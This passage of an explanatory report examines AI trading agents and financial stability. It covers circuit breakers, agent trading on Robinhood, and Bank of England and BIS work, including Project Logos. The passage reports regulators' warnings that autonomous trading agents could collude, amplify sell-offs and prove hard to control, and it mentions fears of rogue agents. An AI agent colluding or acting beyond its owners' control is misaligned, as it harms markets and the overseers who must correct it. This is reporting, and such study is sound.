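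A better design, Limit Up–Limit Down, replaced the single-share halts from April 2013. It blocks trades outside a price band, whereas the earlier rule acted only after a bad trade. This band only partly contained the simulated crash with DeepSeek agents. For most large companies, the limits are 5% either side of the recent average price, so a share averaging $100 can't sell below $95. For most smaller companies, they are 10%. If the price stays at a limit, trading pauses for five minutes. Regulators also tightened the market-wide halts. Trading now stops for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13%, and for the rest of the day after it falls 20%.

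The new rules would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades, but they have also caused problems. On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, according to a research note by SEC staff. Most were exchange-traded funds. Arbitrageurs could not keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it held while trading in the fund or some of those shares was halted. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

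A trading halt can also bring on the fall it is meant to stop, because traders who fear being locked in sell before the market reaches the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing (2024), derives this "magnet effect" from a model. It happened in China in January 2016, under a new rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The market closed early on the rule's first day and again three days later, this time within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that night. Because the two limits were so close, traders had a strong reason to sell quickly once the market had passed the first.

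The US market-wide halts worked better in March 2020, when they stopped trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found little sign of a magnet effect. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

*How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), by Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, makes a more careful comparison, matching Nasdaq trading pauses with similar episodes that did not lead to a pause. The pauses tended to break short-term price trends and helped prices reflect information, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices were higher afterwards. A halt can therefore interrupt the feedback from falling prices to selling without calming the market. The simulated halt had a more encouraging result, keeping LLM agents from deepening a crash, but it blocked only those agents and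 left the value traders free to buy.

### How much do AI agents trade?

Small investors can already let AI agents trade for them. In late May 2026, the US brokerage app Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents, which can trade without a person approving each transaction. Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, The Information reported. That is about one for every 400 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. An agent can use only the money its owner puts into a separate account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Some early users had their agents rebalance a portfolio, which tends to mean selling assets that have risen.

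The accounts' effect on the market depends on the amounts in them as well as their number. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, selling $12 million of a thinly traded share over ten minutes lowered its price by 2.6%. Split across 70,000 accounts, $12 million is about $170 each. Robinhood's agents could therefore move a small company's share price if they all owned the share and sold together, but they could hardly move the whole market.

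Professional use is wider but more cautious. Lyudvig (2026) reports in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of the capital markets firms in a survey regularly use generative AI, though its autonomy remains limited. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this "could change quickly" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Her evidence was a review by an industry standards body, which depends on what firms chose to tell that body.

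An October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, covered financial firms in general. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of firms that answered in full use agents to support decisions that people still control. Some 46% have agents that can act within set restrictions, 22% have agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% have agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, not of trades, and they include agents used for tasks other than trading, such as answering customers' letters.

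Some investors already use language models to trade. Slides by Lopez-Lira for *Can Large Language Models Trade?* list strategies in use with 50 million under management, but don't name the currency. If the figure is in dollars, it is slightly less than the $58 million of buy orders left in the E-mini at the lowest point for buy orders during the 2010 Flash Crash.

People in the business disagree about what comes next, and their interests may affect their answers. In November, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that human traders think agents that could replace them are far away, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. Alex Svanevik, who runs the cryptocurrency data company Nansen, expects trading through agents to be the norm by 2028. He was speaking of cryptocurrency, where bots already trade on the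 exchanges, as *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) notes.

If an AI agent contributed to a crash, investigators would have a harder job than in 2010. Order records would still show who sold what and when, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out that they would not show why, because an LLM agent has no written rule to inspect and its own explanation may be wrong. The agent may also answer differently if given the same information again, and its supplier may have changed the model since the crash. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on checking models, but the new guidance does not cover AI agents. European rules hold a trading firm fully responsible for its algorithms, including those it buys from others.

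### Central banks' warnings and Project Logos

The Bank of England's concern about AI trading has grown faster than its evidence of harm. Jonathan Hall is an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system. His paper *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) asked whether trading programs built on neural networks could threaten stability. According to a summary by the news service FIN, he warned that programs could behave too much alike, making the market brittle, and that their incentives could conflict with the public good. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

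Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers. Simulations give some support to each of these concerns, but there is not yet a documented case of an LLM agent doing any of the three in a real market on a scale that mattered to financial stability.

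The committee as a whole takes a similar position. It regards the use of agents in systemically important functions as still limited, Business Quarter reports, but wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. It also warns that agents could strain the system even if each does exactly what its owner intended. The Bank of England says in its November report that recent incidents have shown how hard agents are to control, both singly and in groups. In a speech covered by EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), US Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr raised the prospect of many traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data.

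In a letter published in April, Breeden rejected MPs' accusation that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. She said it was running simulations of herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. In her June speech, she suggested studying two remedies. Designers could build public goals into the agents' objectives, and authorities could have a kill switch that limits or stops trading across the market if faulty models cause a collapse. Building in public goals would face the same problem as Ouyang and Sui's stabilising prompts, since a firm may earn more by leaving them out. A kill switch would have the same drawbacks as other trading halts if traders could anticipate its use.

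The simulations belong to Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the BIS and Germany's central bank. The project has LLM agents manage portfolios in an artificial market and compares them with managers who follow fixed rules (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The researchers want to see how the agents interpret information, divide their money between assets and respond to limits, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS poster, they will also look for amplification under stress and test ways to change the agents' behaviour.

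The BIS lists Logos as ongoing, and the project has no published results yet. Its comparison with fixed rules could be especially useful, because the sellers of 1987 behaved alike by following a formula, without any AI. If some of the rule-based managers sell after losses or when volatility rises, the project could show whether language models add to a danger that markets already face or merely reproduce it. Because its agents manage portfolios, the results will be more relevant to falls that last for days than to ones that last for minutes, like the E-mini's.
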